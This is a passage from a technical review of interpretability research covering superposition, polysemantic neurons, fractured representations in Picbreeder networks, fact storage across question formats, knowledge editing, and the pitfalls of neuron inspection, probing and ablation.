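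In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) study how much the loss falls when features have overlapping directions. They replace the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, which leaves 1 unchanged but shrinks an interference of 0.1 to 0.001. They then measure how much the network reduces the error compared with always outputting zero. If no directions overlap, the reduction is proportional to *pd*, and a linear network can do no better even with overlaps. With the cube and overlapping directions, the reduction can be proportional to *pd*³, as long as there are more than *d*³ features and each is active less often than about once in *d*³ inputs. For features that are active more often, the upper and lower bounds do not match, so the best possible loss is unknown. The proof also assumes equally important features, values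 symmetric around zero and no constants *b*.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) explains the pentagons and other shapes. Each feature is assigned a share of a dimension, which is 1 if its direction is at right angles to all the others, ½ in an opposite pair and ⅔ in the triangle. The shares add up to at most *d*. When they add up to exactly *d*, the features must divide into groups that occupy subspaces at right angles to one another, with the directions in each group spread evenly. Changing one feature then affects only its own group.

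These proofs assume that the list of features is given and that a single direction represents each one, but some concepts in language models seem to occupy curved or multidimensional shapes. The proofs show that superposition works and when it is worthwhile, but not that training on text produces it.

### Computing with shared neurons

A network must also derive new features from those it stores. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training networks to output the absolute value of each input. Computing the absolute value of *x* takes two neurons, ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*), so a network with 40 neurons could handle only 20 features without sharing, but it was given 100. When the features were dense, meaning often nonzero, the network used each neuron for a single feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons served several features, until all of them did.

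In a similar network, some neurons handled two features with unequal weights. One had input weights of 2 and −½ for the two features and output weights of ½ and 2. Each feature reaches its own output at the correct strength, since 2 × ½ = 1 and ½ × 2 = 1. The second feature leaks into the first output at ½ × ½ = ¼ of its strength, but the first leaks into the second at 2 × 2 = 4 times its strength. Another neuron pushed this larger error below zero, where the final ReLU removed it. Removing that neuron would damage a feature it does not compute.

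*Compressed Computation* (2025) points out that these experiments cannot easily distinguish computation in superposition from other ways of computing many functions with a few neurons, because the hidden layer is smaller than the input.

There are firm limits on any such scheme, which Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derived by counting. Suppose a network must be able to rearrange *n* on-off features into any order, depending only on how its weights are set. There are *n*! possible orders (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), and each needs a different setting. Weights that hold *B* bits in total have 2^*B* settings, so *B* must be at least log₂(*n*!), which grows like *n* log *n*. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of *d*-by-*d* matrices, then *d*² must also grow at least as fast as *n* log *n*. Up to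 constant factors,

*d* ≥ √(*n* log *n*), or equivalently *n* ≤ *d*² / log *d*

The same limits apply to a network that must compute any chosen list of *n* pairwise ANDs, such as "green and square". They hold for any activation function, even if only two input features are ever active and the network may sometimes be wrong. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to the limit, using about √*n* log *n* neurons when the number of active inputs is bounded. Storing *n* features can take as few as about log *n* neurons, so computing with features takes exponentially more neurons than storing them.

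The counting argument also explains how a network can have surplus weights but scarce dimensions. A million one-bit weights have 2^1,000,000 possible settings, enough to specify any ordering of about 68,000 features. That is far more features than the layer's 1,000 neurons, but far fewer than its million weights. The number of weights limits how many features a network can compute, and superposition lets a narrow layer use them. This limit applies only to networks that must be able to perform every task in a large family. A network that performs just one regular task may need far fewer weights.

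Trained networks sometimes find similar solutions. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) describes a scheme in which each output feature is assigned a small set of neurons, called its code. To compute "*x*₃ and *x*₆", for example, neurons 4 and 10 might both calculate ReLU(*x*₃ + *x*₆ − 1). Other features can also use neuron 4, as long as few of them also use neuron 10. Adler and colleagues trained small networks, mostly with one hidden layer, on logical formulas and found such codes in the weights far more often than expected by chance. When the formulas became too large for the codes to fit, accuracy collapsed. They could read the logic of several networks directly from the signs of the weights, which is encouraging for interpretability, but the tasks were almost entirely on-off logic.

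### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

A network can develop polysemantic neurons even when it has enough neurons for every feature, so their presence does not prove that it has run out of room. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that this can happen by accident, and they call it incidental polysemanticity. Before training, the weights are random, so a neuron may happen to respond to two unrelated features. Training can then strengthen both connections instead of moving one feature to another neuron. Lecomte and colleagues found that regularisation and noise in the neurons can both have this effect.

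A rough calculation suggests how common such accidents could be. Suppose each of 100 features is assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron. We should therefore expect about five pairs to share one, even though 900 neurons would be left over if every feature had its own. With 10,000 neurons, the expected number of such pairs falls to about one half.

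Sharing a neuron causes errors only when the features occur together, so training tends to separate features that often co-occur but does little to separate those that never do. Accidental sharing should therefore persist most among rare features, which are also the features most likely to share neurons under superposition theory. Accident and superposition can both explain sharing in the same network, and they lead to similar predictions about which neurons will be hard to interpret.

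How to remove the overlap between features depends on its cause. If the sharing is accidental, better initialisation or a different penalty might remove it without much loss. If the network has too few dimensions, removing the overlap means giving up features or widening the network.

### What would settle the question in language models?

Evidence from real networks is consistent with superposition but does not establish it. Elhage and colleagues noted that polysemantic neurons are more common in the later layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. Their model predicts this if later layers detect more specific, and therefore rarer, features. Barez and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders have extracted millions of features from language models, that many of these are easier to interpret than neurons, and that some affect behaviour. But the same methods can find interpretable features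 in networks without superposition, so the number of features extracted is not a reliable count of the concepts a network represents.

Measurements of polysemanticity are also unreliable because they can confuse it with responses to shared word forms, as *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* described. In the paper's tests on words with several meanings, about 57% of the input pairs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons shared a word form. Word form had an influence in all nine models tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

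Stronger evidence would need to meet two conditions set by Shi and colleagues: the directions of a layer's features overlap, and a single specified decoder can recover every feature to a stated accuracy. The overlap rules out a mere rotation of the axes. If the recoverable features outnumber the layer's dimensions, the layer holds more features than could fit at right angles to one another. Accidental sharing in a layer with spare neurons could produce overlapping directions, but not more recoverable features than dimensions.

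Retraining a network could help to identify why features share neurons. If random initialisation determines which features share a neuron, the pairings should change between runs. The toy models suggest that under superposition the pairings depend partly on which features occur together in the data, so some should recur. If sharing results from a shortage of dimensions, widening a layer while keeping the data fixed should reduce it, and making the features rarer should increase it. None of these comparisons would be decisive alone, because initialisation also affects how features are arranged in superposition, and a wider network may learn more features that fill the added space.

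All of these tests depend on knowing what the features are. Researchers specified the features in the toy models, but in a language model they must estimate them, often with methods that already assume superposition. Barez and colleagues conclude that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact".

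## Does ordinary training scatter one concept across many circuits?

In superposition, several concepts share the same neurons, whereas in fracture, several separate circuits handle the same concept. A circuit is a group of connected neurons that together carry out a computation. Kumar and colleagues' main evidence for fracture comes from small networks that each draw a single picture, and they suspect that large language models have the same problem. The small networks are simple enough to inspect completely, but this also makes it hard to tell how far the result extends.

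### Picbreeder

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site generated a new set of varied offspring. Users could publish a picture for others to develop further. The site had no overall goal, and users often changed direction. For example, someone whose picture of an egg began to look like a teapot could develop the teapot instead. In this way users found butterflies, apples, cars and a skull among a vast number of meaningless blobs.

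Each picture came from its own small neural network, called a compositional pattern-producing network, which takes a pixel's horizontal position *x*, vertical position *y* and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Its neurons use various activation functions. For example, a neuron that computes a bell curve of *x* has the same value at *x* and −*x*, so any pattern that depends only on that neuron has left-right symmetry. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT produced the offspring by changing weights at random and occasionally adding neurons and connections, so the networks began small and grew.

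These networks are unusually easy to study. The picture shows the output for every input in the frame, so two networks that produce the same picture compute the same function over those inputs. Each hidden neuron also has a value at every pixel, so researchers can display its complete behaviour as a picture.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues compared the evolved skull network with one trained by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The evolved network had irregular wiring, with connections that skipped layers, and gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts to train this wiring from random weights. They therefore converted the network into an ordinary layered one that performs exactly the same computation, using extra neurons to copy values from layer to layer. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps on all 256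 × 256 pixels. The trained network's skull looked identical to the evolved network's. Since both layered networks had the same architecture, training could in principle have found the evolved weights.

The evolved and retrained networks are organised very differently inside. In the evolved network, only 24 neurons add a new pattern, and the rest copy earlier patterns. Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the retrained network, the left and right halves do not mirror each other until the output layer, after 12 layers of irregular patches and fine stripes. Networks for a butterfly and an apple showed the same contrast. Retraining with only ReLU neurons also gave disorderly results.

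They then ran weight sweeps, gradually changing one weight while keeping the others fixed and redrawing the picture. In the evolved skull, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. Sweeps of the retrained skull produced only meaningless distortions, and in the retrained apple, a weight that changed the apple's size also changed its stem. Kumar and colleagues chose which sweeps to print, but tried to show both networks at their best and published the full set.

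A simpler picture shows why identical outputs can respond so differently. Suppose a face has bright eyes at *x* = −½ and *x* = ½, and let *g*(*u*) be a narrow bump at *u* = ½ that is zero for negative *u*. Two networks can draw these eyes:

*a* · *g*(|*x*|)

*a* · *g*(*x*) + *b* · *g*(−*x*)

If *a* and *b* are both 1, the two networks draw the same picture. Raising *a* to 2 brightens both eyes in the first network but only the right eye in the second. Moving the eyes apart takes one change to the first network and two to the second. The second network is fractured because it has two separate mechanisms for drawing an eye.

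### The hypothesis and its predicted costs

According to the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, training a network towards a fixed objective, usually by gradient descent, tends to split single concepts into redundant pieces that interfere with one another. Kumar and colleagues compare the result to badly written software in which programmers have copied the same logic into many files. They use the hypothesis to challenge what they call representational optimism, the assumption that good internal representations develop on their own as models and datasets grow.

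They predict three problems. Generalisation should suffer where training data are sparse, because the network has to apply principles it learned elsewhere, and a fractured principle works only in the contexts where training built a piece of it. Creativity should suffer because a new variation usually has to preserve most of the old regularities. For example, a butterfly with one small wing still needs the same pattern, compressed, on that wing. Continual learning should also become harder. If a network has one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics, learning a better method in calculus doesn't improve its arithmetic in physics.

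The weight sweeps bear most directly on creativity because they show which new pictures lie close to the old one. The case for the other two harms rests mainly on reasoning and on examples from language models.

Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning explains much of the difference. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything resembled a skull, and later pictures inherited it. Gradient descent instead fitted a network directly to the finished picture. A language model is similarly trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so it may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before it has learned a general method.

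Gradient descent may not be the main cause of fracture. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, who ran NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm, with Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets and no human users. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the Picbreeder networks that first produced the pictures. Size is only an indirect sign of fracture, but the result suggests that having a fixed target could matter more than which algorithm is used.

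### Would different axes reveal order?

A rotation of the axes can make a tidy representation look mixed, so the retrained skull network may be orderly in some other set of coordinates. This is partly true of the two eyes. Adding the neurons *g*(*x*) and *g*(−*x*) gives a symmetric "both eyes" direction, which no single neuron represents. But the two mechanisms remain separate in the new coordinates, so moving the eyes apart still requires changing the incoming weights of both neurons.

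Kumar and colleagues tested the objection in two ways. They first applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in a layer's activations, ordered by how much the activations vary along each. The retrained skull looked slightly more organised in these coordinates but far less orderly than the evolved one. Because some other rotation might have worked better, they also changed groups of weights along random directions, which is equivalent to sweeping one weight after a random rotation. The evolved network still produced meaningful, symmetric variations, and the retrained one still produced distortions.

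These tests give convincing evidence about symmetry. A sum of symmetric patterns is symmetric, so if some choice of axes made every feature in a layer symmetric, every neuron in that layer would be symmetric too. The retrained network's neurons clearly aren't. The tests are weaker evidence on whether the network keeps the mouth separate from the eyes, because a random direction would mix the two in almost any network. Both tests also use axes at right angles, so they could miss features stored in superposition.

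### How much do history and wiring matter?

The comparison also favours the evolved network in a way that changing axes cannot correct. That small, largely symmetric network happened to draw the skull, and users kept the picture because it was interesting, so it is unsurprising that the two suit each other. Gradient descent had to reproduce the finished picture, including its small departures from symmetry. Kumar and colleagues use the evolved networks to prove that tidy solutions exist, and they do, but they don't show how often we should expect training to find such solutions for pictures with a different origin.

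Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, tested an evolved network's wiring without its evolutionary history. They kept the sparse wiring in its layered form, gave the other weights new random values and trained them with Adam. Many of the resulting neurons were symmetric, so a network can acquire some of this order without the evolutionary history. But the effect was fragile, and training never recovered the original solution.

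They also began with fully connected networks and repeatedly removed one neuron from each pair with very similar activations, retraining after each round. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons showed clearer and more symmetric patterns. Three standard pruning methods left the same number of weights but no comparable order, so it matters which connections remain as well as how many. Order also depended on depth, peaking at a particular number of layers for each picture and declining quickly on either side.

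Do and colleagues measured order as the share of nonzero weights that they could change slightly while the picture still looked like, say, a skull. They used a vision-language model to judge the pictures. This measure is crude because a weight that does almost nothing counts as orderly. In a cleaner test, they trained small ReLU networks to combine three striped patterns and checked whether each neuron followed a single pattern. The proportion of networks that passed was highest with six neurons per layer and fell as the layers widened. With ten runs per setting, this is modest evidence, but it directly links surplus neurons to scattered concepts. Their mathematical explanation is less reliable, because they infer that almost every solution at the best width should be orderly, while their own calculation limits the share to 0.26%.

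Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the butterfly experiment in *Are UFOs Real?* and again found irregular, asymmetric neurons after ordinary training. The replication was not fully independent, because Lehman and Stanley worked on both studies. Adding a penalty during training did produce more regular neurons, so gradient descent can find tidier solutions when it optimises for more than reproducing the picture.

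### Five hidden processes

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They trained transformers on sequences produced by five hidden processes and examined whether the models represented the processes separately.

Suppose there are two hidden switches and, given everything observed so far, the first is on with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.4. If the switches are independent, a factored representation needs only these two numbers, and the probability that both are on is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. A joint representation instead stores a probability for each of the four combinations, which takes three dimensions because the four must add up to 1. It can also express correlations between the switches, but its size grows exponentially with the number of switches.

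Each of the five processes had a state described by three numbers with a fixed sum, so two dimensions were enough to track it. A factored representation therefore needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while a joint one needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. At each step, every process emitted one of three or four symbols, and each of the 432 possible combinations had its own token. The transformer received only these tokens, which did not themselves indicate that five processes had generated the sequence.

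After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the residual stream. By the same measure, a factored representation would need 10 and a joint one 135. Models with a 480-dimensional stream gave a similar result, even though the joint representation would have fit easily. Shai and colleagues also varied one process at a time. The dimensions used by each of the five processes added up to 14, compared with 12 for all of them together, so the subspaces barely overlapped. The separation was already visible in the token embeddings, before the first layer. Models also learned to factor when the processes influenced one another in a chain, as long as their states were uncorrelated given the observed tokens.

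The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that a factored representation would predict less accurately. A replaced token is misleading about all five processes, so evidence that one symbol is wrong is also a reason to distrust the other four. A model that tracks the processes separately loses this information. Even so, at every noise level the models' representations first shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20% of tokens randomised, they stayed near ten. With more noise, they later expanded, and the models made better predictions.

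Shai and colleagues interpret this as an inductive bias, a tendency of the architecture and its training to produce certain solutions even when others fit better. A less specific explanation is that gradient descent often learns the strongest patterns first, and each process alone may be more useful for predicting the next token than the correlations are. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, also tended to learn factored representations, though less clearly in larger networks.

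The remaining 5% of the variance could still contain information that affects the output. The measurement also counts dimensions of activation space, not circuits. A model that kept a separate copy of one process's state for each state of another, in separate directions, would need many more than 11 dimensions, so the experiment largely rules out this form of fracture. However, several sets of weights could still write to the same two dimensions.

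### Why the skull and the sequences give different answers

In the sequences, the five processes vary constantly and appear in many combinations. A model with a separate mechanism for each combination would have to learn the same rule repeatedly. In the skull picture, the mouth never changes width and the eyes never move, so nothing in the data indicates that the two eyes should change together. Shai and colleagues measured how a model represents things that vary in its training data, whereas the weight sweeps tested variations that never occurred in training.

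The two results are therefore compatible. Ordinary training may separate things that vary independently in the data and leave other divisions to chance, such as the choice between colour and shape in the earlier example of green squares and red circles.

The skull is also only roughly symmetric, so a network that uses one mechanism for both halves needs extra parts for the exceptions. Since the network receives *x* directly, it can instead treat the halves separately, and the pixel error does not penalise this duplication. But imperfect regularity can't be the whole explanation, because the noisy sequences did not factor exactly either, and the transformers still began with a factored representation. The experiments also used different architectures and objectives, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

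Kumar and colleagues suggest, as a next step, training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether a shared mechanism for symmetry eventually appears. Do and colleagues fitted three pictures with one network and found that the orderly neurons disappeared. But three pictures are too few to show what would happen if a network were trained on thousands of skulls with different eyes and mouths.

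### The evidence from language models' mistakes

Kumar and colleagues' best-known language-model example is GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. When asked for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered nine in all three trials, but for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese it answered ten in all three. They conclude that GPT-3 had different algorithms for adding different kinds of objects.

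The mistake shows that the type of object affected the answer, which is a sign of entanglement. It is weaker evidence of fracture, because a single adding circuit would make the same mistake if an earlier stage gave it a wrong number. The example is also old, and GPT-4 already answered such questions correctly. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that better answers could come from either a unified mechanism or a larger collection of separate ones. If so, right or wrong answers to such questions cannot establish whether a model uses one mechanism or many.

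Newer examples have the same limitation. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but failed to do the same with words. Sheppard and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes that preserved the prompt's meaning. They also cite contrary evidence that language models represent counting, colours and the days of the week along orderly curves in activation space. They suggest that models may form unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured representations of topics with little. This would fit the contrast between the sequences and the skull, but it remains a conjecture.

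Evidence from inside a model is more informative. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. The model kept track of the board with many narrow rules, whereas a person would use one rule for the whole board. For example, one of the model's rules applied only when a player had just moved to a particular square and two particular neighbouring squares were occupied.

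Fracture is also distinct from the difficulty of interpreting neurons. Kumar and colleagues suggested that superposition and polysemantic neurons are probably consequences of fractured and entangled circuits, but in the toy models, superposition can arise simply because dimensions are scarce. Sheppard and colleagues are more cautious and do not assume that hard-to-interpret representations are bad.

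### One fact in several question formats

A database stores the capital of France once and uses the same entry for every query. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) investigates whether language models do the same when a question changes form, for instance from open-ended to multiple choice.

They first followed 230 facts through 105 saved stages of training of OLMo-3-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. If a model has a single store of facts, a fact it can retrieve in one format should become available in another as soon as the model is competent in that format. This did not happen in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test, and in 50.3% for a model with 32 billion parameters.

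These figures probably overstate how much of the storage is separate. Recognising "Paris" among four options takes less knowledge than producing it, so a single weak memory could be enough for the first but not the second. The results fit this explanation, since facts the model could already recognise carried over to most other formats only 3% to 42% of the time, compared with 40% to 90% for facts it could already produce.

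Elhelo and colleagues then looked for the components behind each combination of a fact and a format. For each one, they trained a mask that selected a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons under three conditions:

- Setting the components to zero should make the model fail on that fact in that format.
- Copying their activations into a prompt with the subject blanked out should restore the answer.
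- Neither intervention should affect the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format.

They found such sets in all four models they examined. In OLMo-2-7B, for questions about countries' official languages, removing a set reduced accuracy on its target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on everything else they measured fell by at most 8%. They tested the sets on wordings they had not used to find them.

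The method searches for separable parts and penalises shared ones, so it would tend to leave out a shared store even if one existed. A model could store each fact in one place and retrieve it by a different route for each format. Copying activations would not reveal this, because activations on the route may already contain the retrieved answer. The experiment does show that a model can lose the ability to recall a fact in one format and still recall it in others.

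To summarise how cleanly they could remove each set, the researchers defined an entanglement score:

Ent = ⅓ [(1 − *T*) + *F* + *K*]

*T* is the drop on the target, *F* the average damage to other facts in the same format, and *K* the average damage to the same fact in other formats. If the target drops by 80% and the side effects are 3% and 7%, the score is (0.20 + 0.03 + 0.07)/3 = 0.10. Scores averaged 0.21 for formats that require the model to recognise an answer and 0.11 for those that require it to produce one. A high score does not always mean overlap, because a removal that reduces the target by only 40% and has no side effects scores 0.20.

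Finally, Elhelo and colleagues let the models write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before answering. The table shows how far Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell on questions about which country a landmark is in.

| Components removed | Direct answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Those for the format being tested | 20–72% | 12–30% |
| Those for whichever other format caused the most damage | At most 8% | 11–31% |

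The first row suggests that written reasoning lets the model reach the fact by another route. The second row fits this idea, since the other routes now matter more. A simpler explanation could be that a long answer gives a damaged model more chances to go wrong.

### Changing a fact after training

Knowledge editing is meant to replace a fact in a trained model, often by locating the layers that seem to store it and changing a few weights there. Unlearning, a related set of methods, is meant to remove the fact. A good edit works for every phrasing of a question about the fact and leaves other facts unchanged. Elhelo and colleagues' results suggest that an edit designed for one question format may leave the old fact available in another format.

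Even the same words can bring back the old fact when they are split into tokens differently. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) found that, across five models and six editing and unlearning methods, the old answer returned for 38.6% of these alternative splits. Making edits hold more widely also changed more of the neighbouring facts. Fine-tuning, which continues the model's ordinary training on new examples, suppressed the old answers more effectively than editing but caused 5.2 times as much spillover.

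It is tempting to attribute the surviving facts to fracture and the spillover to entanglement, but one simple store can produce both. Suppose a weight matrix *W* stores facts as pairs of vectors, so that a question's key *k* retrieves the answer *Wk*. To change the answer to *v*, we can add a correction to the matrix:

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ

If all keys have length 1, the edited question now returns exactly *v*. Any other key *k*′ returns

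*W*′*k*′ = *Wk*′ + (*k* · *k*′)(*v* − *Wk*)

so it receives the correction in proportion to its overlap with *k*. If a different version of the same question has an overlap of 0.3, it receives only 30% of the correction, and the old answer may survive. A neighbouring fact with the same overlap receives 30% of a correction it should not get at all. Strengthening the correction would help the first and harm the second.

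Overlapping keys can't explain the results of Elhelo and colleagues' removals in the same way, because a component set to zero is missing for every prompt. Some of the components that retrieve a fact must therefore differ between formats, even if the fact is stored in one place. A deliberation module that corrects a fact inside a language model would have to check the correction in each format the model might use for that fact.

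## Why do neurons, probes and ablations mislead people who study them?

To correct a fact inside a network, researchers must first find the parts that handle it. This is easiest if each part keeps the same meaning across inputs and only a few parts interact at a time. If ten components act independently, removing each one in turn is enough to predict the effect of removing any combination of them, but if every combination can behave differently, researchers have to test all 1,023. An explanation must also predict the effect of changing a part.

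The basic methods are looking at single neurons, training a classifier on the activations (a probe), and removing components (ablation). These methods work well when a network's parts are separate, but they can produce clear but wrong results when the parts are intertwined.

### Neurons that seem to mean one thing

A common way to interpret a neuron is to run many inputs through the network, collect those that activate the neuron most strongly and look for what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on the final layer of BERT, an early transformer language model from Google. On questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. On sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to dated historical events, and on novels, to characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher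 who used only one of these datasets would have found a convincing but false meaning.

Two annotators both saw a pattern in the ten sentences that most activated a neuron for 80% of the BERT neurons they examined, compared with 14% for random sets of ten sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. But the annotators also found patterns for 82% of random directions in activation space, so a pattern does not show that a neuron is special. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be similar, whether or not the direction represents anything.

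Some meanings did carry over between datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent along a neuron's axis. In the novels, 27% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 5.9% of pairs showed the same trend in both the novels and a set of Wikipedia passages, though this is about twice the share we would expect if the two sets of trends were unrelated.

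Another method avoids the choice of dataset by constructing an artificial input that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) found that the inputs for single neurons generally did not correspond to words. Inputs optimised for 250 to 450 neurons at once came close to real words in meaning, as one would expect if representations of words are distributed across many neurons.

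### Information that a probe finds but the network does not use

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy shows that a probe can extract the property from the activations, but not how much of the computation needed to identify it happens in the probe rather than in the network.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Its control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label, which the word keeps wherever it appears. Since the labels are random, the probe has to memorise them word by word. The table shows the accuracy of three probes on activations from ELMo, another early language model.

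| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe's accuracy on real parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe does almost as well on random labels. Control tasks, which use these random labels, can also change which layer appears to represent a property best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on real labels than its second, but the second gave a larger gap between accuracy on real and random labels.

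*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. The paper's own probe got 74% of these labels right, which would make it the least selective probe compared, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. One possible reason is that any labelling of words is easier to memorise when the representation makes each word easy to identify.

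Even a selective probe cannot show that the network uses what the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs of sentences in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and did about as well on networks trained with mixed tenses. Much of this information came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. When one type of network started with random embeddings, the probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 61%.

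To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers can remove it and see what changes. Amnesic probing takes the direction *w* that a probe relies on and subtracts it from the activation vector *h*:

*h*′ = *h* − ((*h* · *w*) / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

If a network performs worse after a concept is removed, it may have been using that information. But Barez and colleagues warn that removal can be incomplete or damage other concepts. Suppose colour lies along (1, 0) and shape along (0.7, 0.7). Removing the colour direction turns the shape vector into (0, 0.7), which halves the reading along shape's original direction, so the network may do worse even on a task that depends only on shape. If performance does not change, the network may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

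Activation patching takes the part of the activations that a probe reads when the network runs on one input, and copies it into the network's run on another input. If the second run's output changes to match the first input, the network uses something in that part.

### Easy features take up most of the space

Features that matter equally to a network's output can account for very different shares of the variance in a layer, so the many methods that treat the highest-variance features as the most important can mislead. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed this by training small networks to output two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and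 both had the same role in the output, but in the last hidden layer the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%.

Suppose an easy feature sets the first coordinate of a two-dimensional representation to 3 or −3, and a hard feature sets the second to 1 or −1. A classifier can read both features perfectly from the signs, but the easy one accounts for 90% of the variance. If a researcher uses PCA to keep only the direction with the most variance, the hard feature disappears. In one of the trained networks that Lampinen and colleagues studied, two principal components preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

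The same bias affects methods that compare networks by which inputs each network represents similarly. In the example, changing the easy feature moves a point three times as far as changing the hard one, so the easy feature largely determines which inputs look similar. Networks trained on both features looked much like networks trained only on the easy one. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks even looked less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy features.

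Networks represent easy features more strongly partly because they learn them first. Training on the hard feature first reduced the gap but did not close it. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which can leave different traces in the activations. For example, it can compute "exactly one of *x* and *y*" as "*x* or *y*, but not both", or as "*x* without *y*, or *y* without *x*". When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its inputs, the gap vanished. Some image networks with residual connections showed the opposite bias, representing shape more strongly than colour although colour was easier to learn.

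A deliberation module trained on such a layer could inherit its bias toward easy features. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that causal tests do not fully solve the problem, because researchers often use PCA or regression to choose what to test. These researchers may confirm that a prominent feature matters and never look for a faint one. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it, is an extreme case in which every intermediate step is unreadable but the answer is correct. It is too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why learned networks tend towards simpler formats.

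### Features that are not single directions

Some concepts do not fit on a straight line. Sheppard and colleagues, for example, cited evidence that language models represent the days of the week along a curve. Suppose the curve is a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and each following day 51.4 degrees further round. Moving forward one day is then a rotation by that angle, which takes Sunday back to Monday.

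The two coordinates together identify each day of the week, but neither does alone. The first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so a probe that reads only that coordinate can't tell them apart.

Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations to change the output, has a similar problem. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22). This point is outside the circle and still closer to Thursday than to any other day. Rotating by 51.4 degrees would give the next day from any starting point. Barez and colleagues describe recent methods that steer along curved surfaces for this reason.

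A concept may also have no direction in activation space. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe "local concepts", such as mathematics, where sentences about the topic form clusters but no direction leads to more mathematical sentences. A probe that looks for a single direction could miss such a concept even if the network reliably groups the sentences.

### Parts that look idle because others compensate

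Ablation tests what a network does without a component, which seems more direct than probing, but the rest of the network may respond to the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a language model with 7 billion parameters recalls facts. They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the model's answer, and how far the score fell when they replaced that output with one from another prompt.

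For most layers and prompts, replacing a layer's output did less harm than the loss of its direct contribution alone should cause, even though later layers may also depend on that output. In the examples examined, a later attention layer increased its own contribution after the ablation, and late MLP layers, which normally lowered the answer's score, lowered it less.

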